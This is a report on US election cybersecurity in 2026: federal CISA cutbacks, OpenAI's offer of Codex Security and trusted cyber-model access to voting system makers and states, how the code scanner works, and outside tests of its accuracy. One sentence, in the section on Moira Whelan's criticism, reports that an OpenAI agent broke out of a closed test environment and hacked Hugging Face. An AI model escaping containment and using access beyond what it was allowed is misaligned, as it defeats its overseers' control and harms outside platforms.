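# OpenAI's 2026 support for election cybersecurity defenders

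## Who defends US election systems, and what help they had by 2026

States and counties run elections in the United States, even those for Congress and the presidency, and they are mostly responsible for keeping hackers out of the computers that elections depend on. In 2026, ahead of the midterm elections to Congress on 3 November, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offered briefings to state election authorities and security tools to companies that make voting equipment. By then the federal government had withdrawn much of the free security help it had given election offices since 2017, and many of those offices were looking for a replacement.

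### The parts of an election system

An election system includes the equipment, software and websites that officials use to register voters, check them in, count votes and publish results. No single body owns all of it, and some parts are far more exposed to attack than others.

| Part | What it does | Who owns and runs it | Internet connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registration database | Holds the list of people entitled to vote | The state, while counties enter and correct records; a contractor often supplies the software | Normally online: county offices log in from a distance, and most states let voters register or check their record on the web |
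| Electronic poll book | Tablet or laptop on which poll workers check voters in | County or town, which buys or leases it from a vendor | Varies: some devices hold an offline copy of the list, others update over a network all day |
| Vote-counting and ballot-marking equipment, with the computer that sets up ballots and adds up totals | Records and counts votes | Usually the county; a voting system manufacturer supplies and maintains it | Normally offline, though some places send unofficial totals by modem |
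| Results website | Shows unofficial totals on election night | State or county, often with a hosting company | Open to the public |
| Office network | Carries email, documents and everyday work | County or town, often through its general IT department | Online |

Keeping the counting equipment offline helps less than it might seem to. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, has warned that attackers can often reach election infrastructure from an ordinary office network (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). They get into one computer through a known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and then move from machine to machine. A temporary worker can also unknowingly carry malicious files into an election system on a memory stick. Free Speech For People (2026),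 an advocacy group that has warned about voting security for years, quoted another CISA report in which the agency's own testers took full control of networks "within hours or days" in multiple cases. An attacker who controlled a county's network would still have to do more to control its vote count, and the group found no evidence in the same set of documents that anyone had manipulated votes in 2020.

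Voter registration databases have drawn the most break-in attempts. CISA counted attempts in all 50 states over the past decade, with confirmed break-ins in at least 20 states, according to Coker. An intruder may only copy names and addresses without changing anything. The FBI and CISA said in an undated notice, which HSToday reposted, that they had no reports of cyber activity ever preventing a registered voter from casting a ballot or compromising a ballot already cast.

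Backups explain part of that record. The Center for Election Innovation & Research's *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report* (2024) found that every state regularly copies its registration database, and all but one keep a copy offline. It also found that several states that use electronic poll books do not require local officials to keep paper poll books and provisional ballots on hand in case the devices fail. In 2016, voters cast a quarter of all votes on machines that left no paper record, but nearly every vote now has one that officials can check by hand, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026).

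An attacker who wants to cause trouble therefore has easier targets than voting machines. The security firm Check Point reached the same conclusion in a study reported in Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says*. It expected attackers to target campaign accounts, fundraising platforms, public websites and local governments, which tend to have older technology and small security teams. It cited ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computers and demand payment, on Winona County, Minnesota, and Foster City, California.

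Several national bodies support the local offices. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, registers voting system manufacturers and certifies their products against voluntary standards, but it does not defend networks. The officials who run elections in the states meet through the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) and its counterpart for election directors, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED). Neither association has authority over its members, but a federal agency or company that wants to reach all the states at once usually goes through them.

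### Hacking and influence operations

Someone who attacks an election system, such as a poll book, wants to read, change or block something in its computers. An influence operation targets voters. It is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, and it requires accounts and an audience but no break-in. Software updates, backups and paper ballots help protect election systems, and taking down fake accounts disrupts influence operations, but neither set of defences works against the other threat.

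Attackers can also combine the two, and a small breach is enough. According to a US indictment announced in 2021, Iranian hackers exploited a badly configured state election website in the autumn of 2020 and downloaded records on more than 100,000 voters. They then spread a video in which someone appeared to use stolen voter records to produce fraudulent absentee ballots. The theft gave the hackers no access to ballots or to the count, but it gave them real voter data to show in support of the false story.

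Sometimes a fault in an election system involves no intruder, and defenders have to show quickly, to people inclined to doubt it, that the fault did not alter the result. After the 2020 election, CISA specialists had to explain to senior officials what had gone wrong in Antrim County, Michigan, which had become part of the claim that hackers had changed the presidential vote. A clerk had made a mistake when updating ballot styles, according to a ProPublica article that Techdirt carried as *Inside Trump's Effort To "Take Over" The Midterm Elections*.

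### The federal help built after 2016

In 2016 Russian actors scanned state election systems and tried to break into them. In response, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure in January 2017, putting it in the same class as dams and power plants. The next month NASS passed a bipartisan resolution asking the new administration to rescind the designation, and many officials feared a federal takeover of elections, as Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) recounts. They changed their minds because the help stayed voluntary. Matt Crane, then a county clerk in Colorado, had worried about federal overreach but later worked for CISA as a contractor, helping counties use its services.

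Congress created CISA within DHS in 2018. Its services were free to election offices. Staff scanned the offices' systems for vulnerabilities, tried to break in to find weak points (a penetration test), and ran tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices, according to Norden (2026), *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*. Norden gave this testimony to a forum of House Democrats for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Brennan Center estimates that the federal government also spent over $1 billion on election technology between 2018 and 2024.

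Alongside CISA, a nonprofit called the Center for Internet Security used federal money to run two centres for sharing warnings. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) served state and local governments in general, while the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), set up in February 2018, served election offices. When one county noticed an attack, the EI-ISAC could alert the others. Previously, thousands of separate offices had known little about what was happening outside their own states. The EI-ISAC also offered software that blocks known malicious web addresses and monitoring of individual machines for signs of intrusion. CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024) identified small jurisdictions as gaining the most from these services and put the EI-ISAC's membership at more than 3,500.

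Federal agencies also briefed election officials and manufacturers on what foreign governments were attempting, which was information no state could produce for itself. They gave some of these people security clearances so they could hear classified details. On election days from 2018 to 2024, CISA ran a war room where federal, state and local staff could compare reports as they came in.

### What the government cut, and its reasons

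The cuts began within weeks of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. CISA announced a review of its election work and put more than a dozen election staff on leave, and the FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence operations. In March the administration cut $10 million from the two sharing centres (Karnowski and Smyth, 2025, *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries*), a sum Votebeat describes as their annual funding. About 1,000 CISA employees, roughly a third of the workforce, lost their jobs, and according to ProPublica the agency eventually fired or transferred everyone who specialised in elections. The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dissolved the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had tracked influence efforts by other governments. In November 2025, when several states voted, CISA did not open its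 situation room. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would end CISA's election security programme, Route Fifty reported in June 2026.

The administration says CISA had strayed from its job. A DHS spokesperson told ProPublica that the changes responded to "a ballooning budget concealing a dangerous departure from its statutory mission", and accused the agency of electioneering. When Votebeat asked in January 2026, a CISA spokesman also accused the agency of censorship. These accusations draw on a years-old Republican complaint about CISA's work with state officials and social media companies on false claims about elections. Even if that complaint is entirely fair, it does not explain the cuts very well, because they also fell on vulnerability scans, penetration tests and warnings about malicious web domains, which have nothing to do with speech.

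In November 2025, CISA told Karnowski and Smyth that it remained ready to help protect election infrastructure and that its experts would give election guidance if asked. Two months later, its spokesman said it was false to suggest that the agency was not communicating with state and local partners, but he did not immediately answer when Votebeat asked which services it still provided.

The help election officials received depended on where they worked. Los Angeles County still received threat intelligence, network monitoring and equipment tests, although local offices now had to pay for some services that had been free. California's state government got little or no help with its election that month, and CISA had pulled out of a joint task force there in September. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said his state had never stopped receiving some help, including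 free checks of its public websites. His office had also hired a departing CISA election adviser, which not every state could do.

Election defenders lost funding, and some also lost trust in CISA. In June 2025 hackers broke into the Arizona secretary of state's online portal for candidates and replaced candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes brought in state officials at once but delayed telling CISA because, according to Norden, his office no longer trusted the agency to work with it in good faith. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had also begun withholding sensitive information from CISA. Some companies feared that data about vulnerabilities in their products might leak or be used against them.

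A later disclosure made that fear look less far-fetched. Mannix and Clark (2026), in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine*, published by ProPublica on 19 October, reported that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS had asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, examine it and report its findings so that they could go to the White House. The appointees directed CISA not to tell the machine's maker about any flaws, contrary to the agency's usual practice. One former official feared that the findings would be used to discredit election results the administration disliked. CISA staff replied that the request was impossible, partly because the people with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually dropped it. The account of the request rests on two unnamed former officials.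 Even so, a company would have reason to hesitate before showing the government its weaknesses.

### What local officials reported

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* is the best measure of how far states and counties had replaced lost federal support. Between 27 January and 26 February 2026, the centre emailed 8,760 local election officials, and 834 answered. Three quarters had received no additional resources from their state or local government to make up for the federal cuts. Only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully replaced what was lost, according to Norden's testimony. Forty-five percent were satisfied with federal support, down from 52 percent in 2024, and 80 percent said their budgets would have to grow over the next five years.

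The centre weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size and gives a margin of error of 3 points. That margin accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that worried officials were more likely to reply, and fewer than one in ten of those invited did. The Brennan Center also openly criticizes the cuts. Even so, 75 percent is far from any figure that would suggest the gap had closed, and the question about extra resources is more about fact than mood.

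Among respondents, 86 percent thought they would benefit from government security training, and 83 percent from government guidance on new threats. Sixteen percent used AI in their work, up from 5 percent in 2024, mostly to draft social media posts and make graphics. Nearly half wanted government guidance on how to use AI, and 19 percent had already heard from AI vendors.

Some replacements existed. The EI-ISAC continued as a paid membership body, and by April 2026 at least 13 states had bought MS-ISAC membership for all their government offices. Former CISA staff helped start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and advice for election officials. Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 for penetration tests alone, a fortieth of what the federal government had saved by defunding both centres nationwide.

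### CISA's return in the summer of 2026

On 10 August, 85 days before the midterms, CISA spoke with state election officials on a conference call hosted by NASS, one of the agency's first broad approaches to them that year. Landers and Adams, reporting for PBS NewsHour, spoke to three people who took part in the call, which lasted about an hour. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, did most of the talking. The agency promised cybersecurity and physical assessments on request and advised officials to work through its regional directors. It acknowledged that foreign actors were trying to influence the election but gave no specifics.

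CISA's briefing was poorly received. Weeks earlier, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whose department oversees CISA, had threatened to prosecute election officials who did not cooperate with the administration. One official asked why states should trust an agency whose boss wanted to jail their officials. Another compared the briefing to "security theater". When someone asked about tabletop exercises, penetration tests and intelligence briefings, some participants found the answer noncommittal, and it was unclear whether any of these would take place before November.

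Mullin had promised a written plan by mid-August, but it appeared on 24 September, 40 days before the vote and after early voting had begun in Minnesota. The 13-page document listed free services, including penetration tests, and said DHS had consistently supported CISA's work for election officials. Several secretaries of state disputed that in *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. They said penetration tests and live exercises had not been available in the run-up to the midterms. The plan also named no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China for 2026. Arizona still intended to accept federal help on election day despite its quarrel with the agency, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep, some election officials say*. But on the eve of the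 vote, the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), expected CISA to be largely absent the next day.

### AI that finds software flaws

While this help was shrinking, AI models became much better at finding vulnerabilities. A model can read through a program, look for places where unexpected input would make it misbehave, and work out how to trigger the fault. An attacker can use that finding to break in, and a manufacturer can use it to write a repair, so the advantage goes to the side that looks first and acts on what it finds. Voting system manufacturers have a head start because they have their own source code, which outsiders generally lack. But a repair protects nobody until counties install it, and certification can slow that down.

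In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too risky to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could search their own systems for flaws first. The Brennan Center thought the danger to elections was real but different only in degree from what officials had prepared for. Some experts with access to the model had pointed out that a human researcher could have found the same flaws. The difference in degree still matters, because amateurs might soon manage what had previously taken the resources of a government. The centre urged Anthropic to consider extending its protections to election software. Five weeks later, OpenAI made an offer to the manufacturers.

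## What OpenAI offered in May 2026 and added in October

OpenAI published the offer on 27 May 2026, 160 days before the midterms, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The plan also covered accurate information about voting and results, ways to identify AI-generated images, enforcement against people who misuse OpenAI's models, and checks for political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It described the help for people who defend election systems in two short paragraphs, with all the specific commitments in one sentence.

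### Tools for manufacturers, briefings for states

OpenAI wrote that AI has a critical role in protecting digital infrastructure, including the systems that support elections. It said it had offered "registered voting system manufacturers" in the US two parts of Daybreak, the cyber defence programme it had just launched. Codex Security searches a developer's source code for vulnerabilities, checks them and helps to repair them. Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer security requests.

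The manufacturers had therefore already received the offer when the public heard of it. OpenAI did not say when it made the offer, how many companies it had approached or what the price was. In October, OpenAI specified that "registered" meant registered with the Election Assistance Commission.

Manufacturers were a sensible place to start because they hold the source code that Codex Security needs, and one repair can serve every county that uses the product. But the May offer left out companies that make no voting systems, such as contractors that only build voter registration databases or host results websites. Those systems are normally online, while the voting systems that the offer covered are the part of an election system that outsiders find hardest to reach.

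OpenAI's offer to states was less specific. It said it was "engaging" NASS and NASED, the two national associations of state election officials, to ensure that state authorities "are briefed on the latest cyber capabilities and our tools for defenders". This does not establish that any briefing had taken place or that states would be able to use the tools.

OpenAI had already spent a week in April briefing federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, on its new security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). About 50 federal cyber defenders attended a demonstration in Washington. Those briefings were not specifically about elections, and a briefing for a state's technology department may never reach the people who run its elections. Going through NASS and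 NASED would at least get the information to election officials.

Some news reports made the May offer sound more generous to the states than it was. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*, the first report of the plan, opened by saying that OpenAI was offering its cybersecurity products to state officials, although a later bullet point correctly named the manufacturers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* said that OpenAI had made both tools available to election officials. Both outlets also said that OpenAI was already briefing the two associations. The trade publication Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* correctly reported that OpenAI was offering the products to manufacturers and trying to arrange briefings for states.

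### The October update

On 20 October, two weeks before the election, OpenAI added an update to the top of the same page. Two sentences of the update were about election defenders.

| | 27 May | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Voting system manufacturers | Offer of Codex Security and TAC | Offer of "special access to models for cyber defense" through Daybreak |
| State election authorities | Briefings, which OpenAI hoped to arrange through NASS and NASED | Offer of the same special access, on the likelier reading |
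| Election service vendors | No mention | OpenAI "working with" them |
| Price | No mention | No cost |

The row on the states relies on an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI wrote that it had offered free access to manufacturers "registered with the U.S. Election Assistance Commission and state election authorities". This probably means that it had offered access to both manufacturers and states. In May the company had used the phrase "state election authorities" for the officials it wanted to brief, and it said the access was meant to help recipients "identify weaknesses and harden election infrastructure", which is work that states do too. Read strictly, though, the sentence could cover only manufacturers registered with both the commission and the states, in which case OpenAI had offered the states nothing new.

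In the update, OpenAI was clearer about the price than the product, and it no longer mentioned Codex Security or TAC by name in connection with elections. "Special access to models" sounds like TAC, but it is unclear from the phrase whether a manufacturer could also run Codex Security on its code for free. The difference may be small for a state, because election offices seldom have the source code of the equipment their counties use. They would probably benefit more from a model that helps them examine the systems they run themselves, such as databases and websites.

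If the "elections services vendors" in the October update included the companies behind registration databases, poll books and results websites, the update extended OpenAI's support to the exposed systems that the May offer had missed. OpenAI did not name the vendors or describe the work.

Alongside the free access, OpenAI made broader offers that autumn. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September, it committed $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. A week later, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. The agreement waived a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month and halved the price of usage. OpenAI extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. A county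 election office could presumably claim the discount as part of its local government, but nothing in the offer was designed for elections.

It is unclear how long the states had to use the free access. "We've offered" could describe an offer made in June or one made the previous week. A state that first learned of the offer from the update had 14 days to get approval, train someone, examine its systems and fix what it found, while early voting was under way in much of the country. Several secretaries of state had already called CISA's September plan too late.

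### Who accepted

In May and October, OpenAI did not name any manufacturer or state that had accepted its offer, or say how many vulnerabilities had been found or fixed. Press reports on the plan did not provide this information either. By early December, no public statement about using the tools had surfaced from manufacturers such as ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Liberty Vote, from NASS or NASED, or from any state. The best indication of take-up is OpenAI's remark that it was working with vendors, which suggests that at least some companies had responded.

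This silence is weak evidence that nobody accepted. Many Americans already distrust voting machines, so a manufacturer that announced it was searching its products with a powerful new tool would invite questions about what the tool had found. Some election technology companies were already withholding such information from CISA, partly for fear of leaks. But OpenAI would have gained from naming a well-known customer, and it could have published the number of participating companies without exposing anyone's weaknesses. Without that number, the public record shows only that OpenAI made the offer.

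OpenAI's two texts also do not mention county election offices, which usually own the counting equipment. Neither describes security tools for election authorities outside the United States, although OpenAI presented the plan as covering elections around the world and brought live vote counts from Brazil into ChatGPT.

OpenAI also did not promise election offices a private feed of threat intelligence, meaning regular warnings about who is attacking and how. The company pointed to its public reports on people who misuse its models. OpenAI's offer could replace some of the vulnerability testing that states had lost, but not the exchange of warnings that the federally funded EI-ISAC had run.

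### The bill on AI guidelines for election offices

OpenAI also endorsed two Senate bills in the May plan. S. 1213 would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. S. 2346, the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, concerns election offices. Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in July 2025 with Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Mark Kelly.

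S. 2346 would give the Election Assistance Commission 60 days from enactment to publish voluntary guidelines for state and local election offices. The commission would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. The guidelines would cover the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, the cybersecurity risks that AI poses to election offices, and how AI-generated material affects accurate information and public trust. The commission would also have to study how AI was used in the 2024 elections, report by 31 July 2026, and update the guidelines based on its findings.

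OpenAI argued that the guidelines were especially important because the most capable models had become better at cyber work. The Brennan Center's survey had found that many local officials also wanted such guidance. But the bill contains no money for election offices and would not require them or AI companies to do anything, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing it. Tim Bernard, a technology policy analyst, made a similar point in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), writing that neither of the two bills appeared to place any burden on the companies whose models produce deceptive media.

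In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration and had received no votes, according to *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. The same committee, then chaired by Klobuchar, had sent an earlier version to the full Senate with a favourable report in May 2024, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation*. S. 2346 would have had to become law by 4 September for the 60-day deadline to fall by election day. The date for the study has now passed too, so Congress would need to change it for the bill to work.

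### How people responded

David Becker, executive director of the Center for Election Innovation & Research, was the only election expert CyberScoop quoted on the plan. He said it was "always a good thing" when platforms accept an obligation to give their users accurate information, and that OpenAI appeared to be doing so. He was praising the voting information and live results in ChatGPT. His quoted remarks did not mention the security tools, so they are not evidence that election security specialists found those tools useful. CyberScoop reported that parts of the plan repackaged earlier announcements, but that the partnership with the Associated Press on election results was new.

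Becker's emphasis was typical of the time. In 2024 OpenAI and other large technology companies had signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in elections, which some critics thought too weak. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to technology companies again. According to Bernard, he recommended measures to stop people making and spreading deceptive election content and to make such content less credible. On the day of OpenAI's October update, senior Democrats in Congress complained that companies were "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). They wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Most of this pressure concerned what voters might see, so a company could respond to it without giving election offices any tools.

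Helping election offices also carries a political risk for a technology company. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, donated money for election infrastructure. Bernard considers the donation politically neutral, but Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail. OpenAI has not explained why it approached the states through NASS and NASED. The two associations have members from both parties, so working through them would make it harder to accuse the company of favouring one party.

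In August, Moira Whelan, technology adviser to the organisation CaraDem, made a broader criticism in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*. Whelan (2026) argued that election authorities have no standing channel to the threat data that security companies hold. Any help they get tends to come one election at a time. She wanted a neutral, non-commercial intermediary, preferably run by civil society groups, that election offices could trust with sensitive information. CaraDem is involved in designing one, so she has a stake in the proposal.

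Whelan did not discuss OpenAI's offer, which only partly addresses her criticism. NASS and NASED gave the company a point of contact, which she says technology firms generally lack. But OpenAI announced its help for a particular election and did not say how long the free access would last. Whelan also noted that in July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Election officials would reasonably ask about that incident before deciding whether to let OpenAI's models examine a voter database.

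### What other companies offered

In June 2026 Bernard compared the main AI companies' election plans. On cybersecurity, OpenAI's plan was the only one he found that directed advanced AI tools specifically to election defenders.

Anthropic had the most obvious opportunity to do the same, because it had already opened Claude Mythos to roughly fifty organisations through Project Glasswing. Whelan wrote that Anthropic had invited no election authority or election technology vendor, and attributed this to AI companies having their customers and revenue elsewhere. Anthropic had not given a reason, so her explanation is a guess, and OpenAI's approach to the manufacturers shows that a company under similar commercial pressure could choose differently. Election offices may still have benefited indirectly, because Microsoft, Google and Cisco took part in Glasswing, and any flaw they repair in ordinary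 office software removes one way into a county's network.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) came out on 24 April, the day after the Brennan Center made its appeal about election software. It first discussed giving voters accurate and impartial answers. As of June, Bernard had found no security work by Anthropic specifically for elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), from 14 October, described the company's safeguards and how people used its chatbot, Claude, for politics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), from 3 December, reported that more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai on election day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the October analysis.

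Google had several cyber defence programmes open to people involved in elections, but Bernard saw no clear AI element in them. That does not make them less useful, since a small office may gain more from well-protected accounts than from a model that reads source code. Microsoft had promised to help protect election infrastructure before the 2024 election, but had apparently not updated its commitments for 2026. Bernard was writing in June and noted that several firms had published their 2024 plans later in the year, so either company could have added something before November.

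## Codex Security: how the code-checking tool works

Codex Security is the part of OpenAI's offer that lets a voting system manufacturer look for flaws in its own software. A language model reads the code, traces what the program does with incoming data, and runs tests to check whether an apparent flaw is real. It then drafts a repair, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. According to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, the tool does not rely on comparing code with a list of known dangerous patterns, as many older scanners do, or on fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it crashes.

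### One scan, from code to repair

A hypothetical voter-lookup website lets voters enter a name and date of birth to see their registration record, including their home address and polling place. The developers made the site check that the details entered are valid, but forgot to make it check that the record it displays belongs to the same person, so one visitor can see another's record.

A developer first gives Codex Security access to the site's source code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud version makes a temporary copy in an isolated container and can take up to several days to study it. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells users to expect the first pass to take a few hours, or longer for large projects.

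OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* describes the scan's five phases. In the first, the tool drafts a threat model, a short description of what an attacker could reach and what needs protecting. For the lookup site, the draft might note that anyone on the internet can submit the form, that home addresses are sensitive, and that visitors should see only their own records. The developers can edit this draft, and *Improving the threat model* recommends doing so first if the findings seem off target. They might add that some voters, such as victims of domestic violence, have a legal right to keep their addresses secret, a fact the tool could not find in the code.

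In the second phase, the tool looks for plausible flaws by following data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. On the lookup site, it would follow a visitor's request to the line that fetches a record and find no check along the way that the record belongs to that visitor. This is still only a possible flaw, because the check could be elsewhere in the program.

The third phase, validation, is meant to settle that. Where possible, the tool tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment. For example, it could run a copy of the lookup site with two invented voters and check whether one can view the other's record. If it cannot run the site there, it can check the suspected flaw in other ways and record what remains unproven.

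Next, the tool works out whether an attacker could realistically reach the flawed code and how much damage would follow. If the lookup page is public, a stranger could collect voters' addresses, so the flaw is serious. It would be less urgent on a page that only election staff can open. In the last phase, the tool produces a report with the evidence, a severity rating and a list of the areas the scan did not cover.

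A person now decides which findings to accept. OpenAI tells reviewers to check what the scan covered before they read the findings, and to dismiss any finding that its evidence does not support. Once someone accepts the voter-lookup finding, the tool can draft a patch that adds the missing check, along with a test that will fail if the flaw returns. According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the site's code does not change until a developer has read the draft changes and applied them. The tool then repeats the original test, looks for ways around the repair, and confirms that voters can still see their own records. Even if the repair passes, a person has to close the finding, and the patch still has to go through the developers' normal review and release process.

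Some decisions depend on policy. The state may want voters to be able to look up a relative's polling place, and the strictest repair would then break a feature officials intended. OpenAI says the tool should ask about such a policy rather than guess. The developer may not know the answer, especially if they work for a contractor, so someone at the election office would need to be available.

### From Aardvark to the June 2026 update

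OpenAI launched the first version, called Aardvark, on 30 October 2025 as a private beta for a small group of partners. It ran on GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* already described most of the later process, from the threat model to a proposed patch that a person reviews. According to the *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form*, participants had to keep their code on the cloud service GitHub. That would have ruled out any manufacturer that kept its code only on its own computers.

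On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, including businesses and universities, as a research preview. The first month was free. OpenAI reported in *Codex Security now in research preview* that over the previous 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a program's code) and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI also said the rate of false alarms had fallen by more than half during the beta. It did not give the starting rate, so the number of remaining false alarms is unknown.

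The 22 June update, which OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026), was more useful to a company with a lot of old code. It improved a plugin that runs Codex Security inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026), developers could now scan a folder of code that had no recorded history of changes. They could also give the tool a backlog of flaws from other scanners or outside researchers, and have it work out which still applied and which to deal with first.

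In late July, OpenAI released a command-line version in beta. By late November, it was advertising a choice between scans that run entirely on remote computers and a plugin that runs scans and stores findings on the user's own machine. The plugin should make it easier for a manufacturer to keep a list of its weaknesses private, but the model still runs on OpenAI's servers, so even a local scan sends code to OpenAI.

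### What the usage figures show

According to OpenAI, Codex Security scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases between its March launch and the June update. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed".

OpenAI did not explain how the software makes that judgement. The obvious method is to scan the code again to see if the flaw is still there, but a finding can disappear without anyone repairing it. Developers may have deleted that part of the program for other reasons, the flaw may never have been real, or the second scan may have missed it. *Antaeus* (2026), a study of flaws in program logic, repeatedly tested general coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex but not Codex Security. On average, each agent found a given confirmed flaw in fewer than 60 percent of its runs. If Codex Security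 were that inconsistent and relied on a single repeat scan, it would often count unrepaired flaws as fixed.

The 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed are better evidence, because somebody presumably looked at each repair. That is a little over two for each of the 30,000 codebases. OpenAI did not publish the total number of findings, so outsiders cannot calculate what share led to a repair. The figures also do not show how many repairs reached users, or whether any of the codebases were related to elections.

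OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. It set up Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help patch open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Such software often has only a handful of maintainers. OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and patches before passing them on, so that maintainers do not have to sort through thousands of poor reports. More than 30 projects signed up, including the programming language Python. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of patches that projects accepted. Election software that uses any of the repaired components can benefit once its maker adopts the new versions.

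Wider evidence suggests that fixing vulnerabilities is still the slow part. *SoK* (2026), a review with contributors from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix had not changed noticeably.

### Outside tests of missed flaws and false alarms

When OpenAI launched Aardvark, it said the tool had found 92 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of test codebases. Testers had planted some of those vulnerabilities. Outside researchers have since reported much lower figures for Codex Security, though under different conditions.

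*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested Codex Security on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as the Firefox browser. A tool got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the flaw. Codex Security, using the model GPT-5.6 sol, found 126 of the 265, or 47.5 percent. The same model without Codex Security found 55.8 percent at about a fifth of the cost. Codex Security fell behind mostly because it returned an empty report for 72 of the changes.

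This is a poor result for a specialised tool, but the test excluded much of what distinguishes it. The researchers limited it to the changed code and its direct supporting code, and ruled out long builds and tests. This gave the tool less chance to reproduce a flaw before reporting it, which may explain some of the empty reports. The choice of model also made a large difference. The newer GPT-6 sol found 76.2 percent without Codex Security.

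The voter-lookup flaw is a logic error, meaning that the program runs as written, but the code leaves out a rule. In the test, Codex Security found 34 percent of the logic errors, compared with 61 percent of the errors in how programs handle memory.

A second test used full scans of web applications, which are more like a voter-lookup site than a browser is. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested several tools on 108 known vulnerabilities in 20 applications. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security identified the right file for 80 of them, but came within two lines of the right place for only 34. It typically pointed a few lines too high, often at the start of the faulty function. A developer could probably find the problem from there, so the higher figure is a better guide to what the tool can detect.

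The researchers work for Snyk, whose scanner scored highest, at 89. Their two-line rule suited that scanner, since allowing ten lines left its score unchanged but raised Codex Security's from 34 to 71. Under both rules, Codex Security missed a substantial share of the flaws, so a manufacturer could not treat a clean scan as proof that its product was safe.

Neither study measured the rate of false alarms. In the Snyk test, Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol reported 267 findings, nearly eight for each vulnerability it located to within two lines. The rest were not necessarily false alarms. Tal and colleagues checked a selection of findings that several tools had reported but their answer key lacked, and at least seven were real, new vulnerabilities. Each of the seven had been reported by at least one of the three versions of Codex Security in the test.

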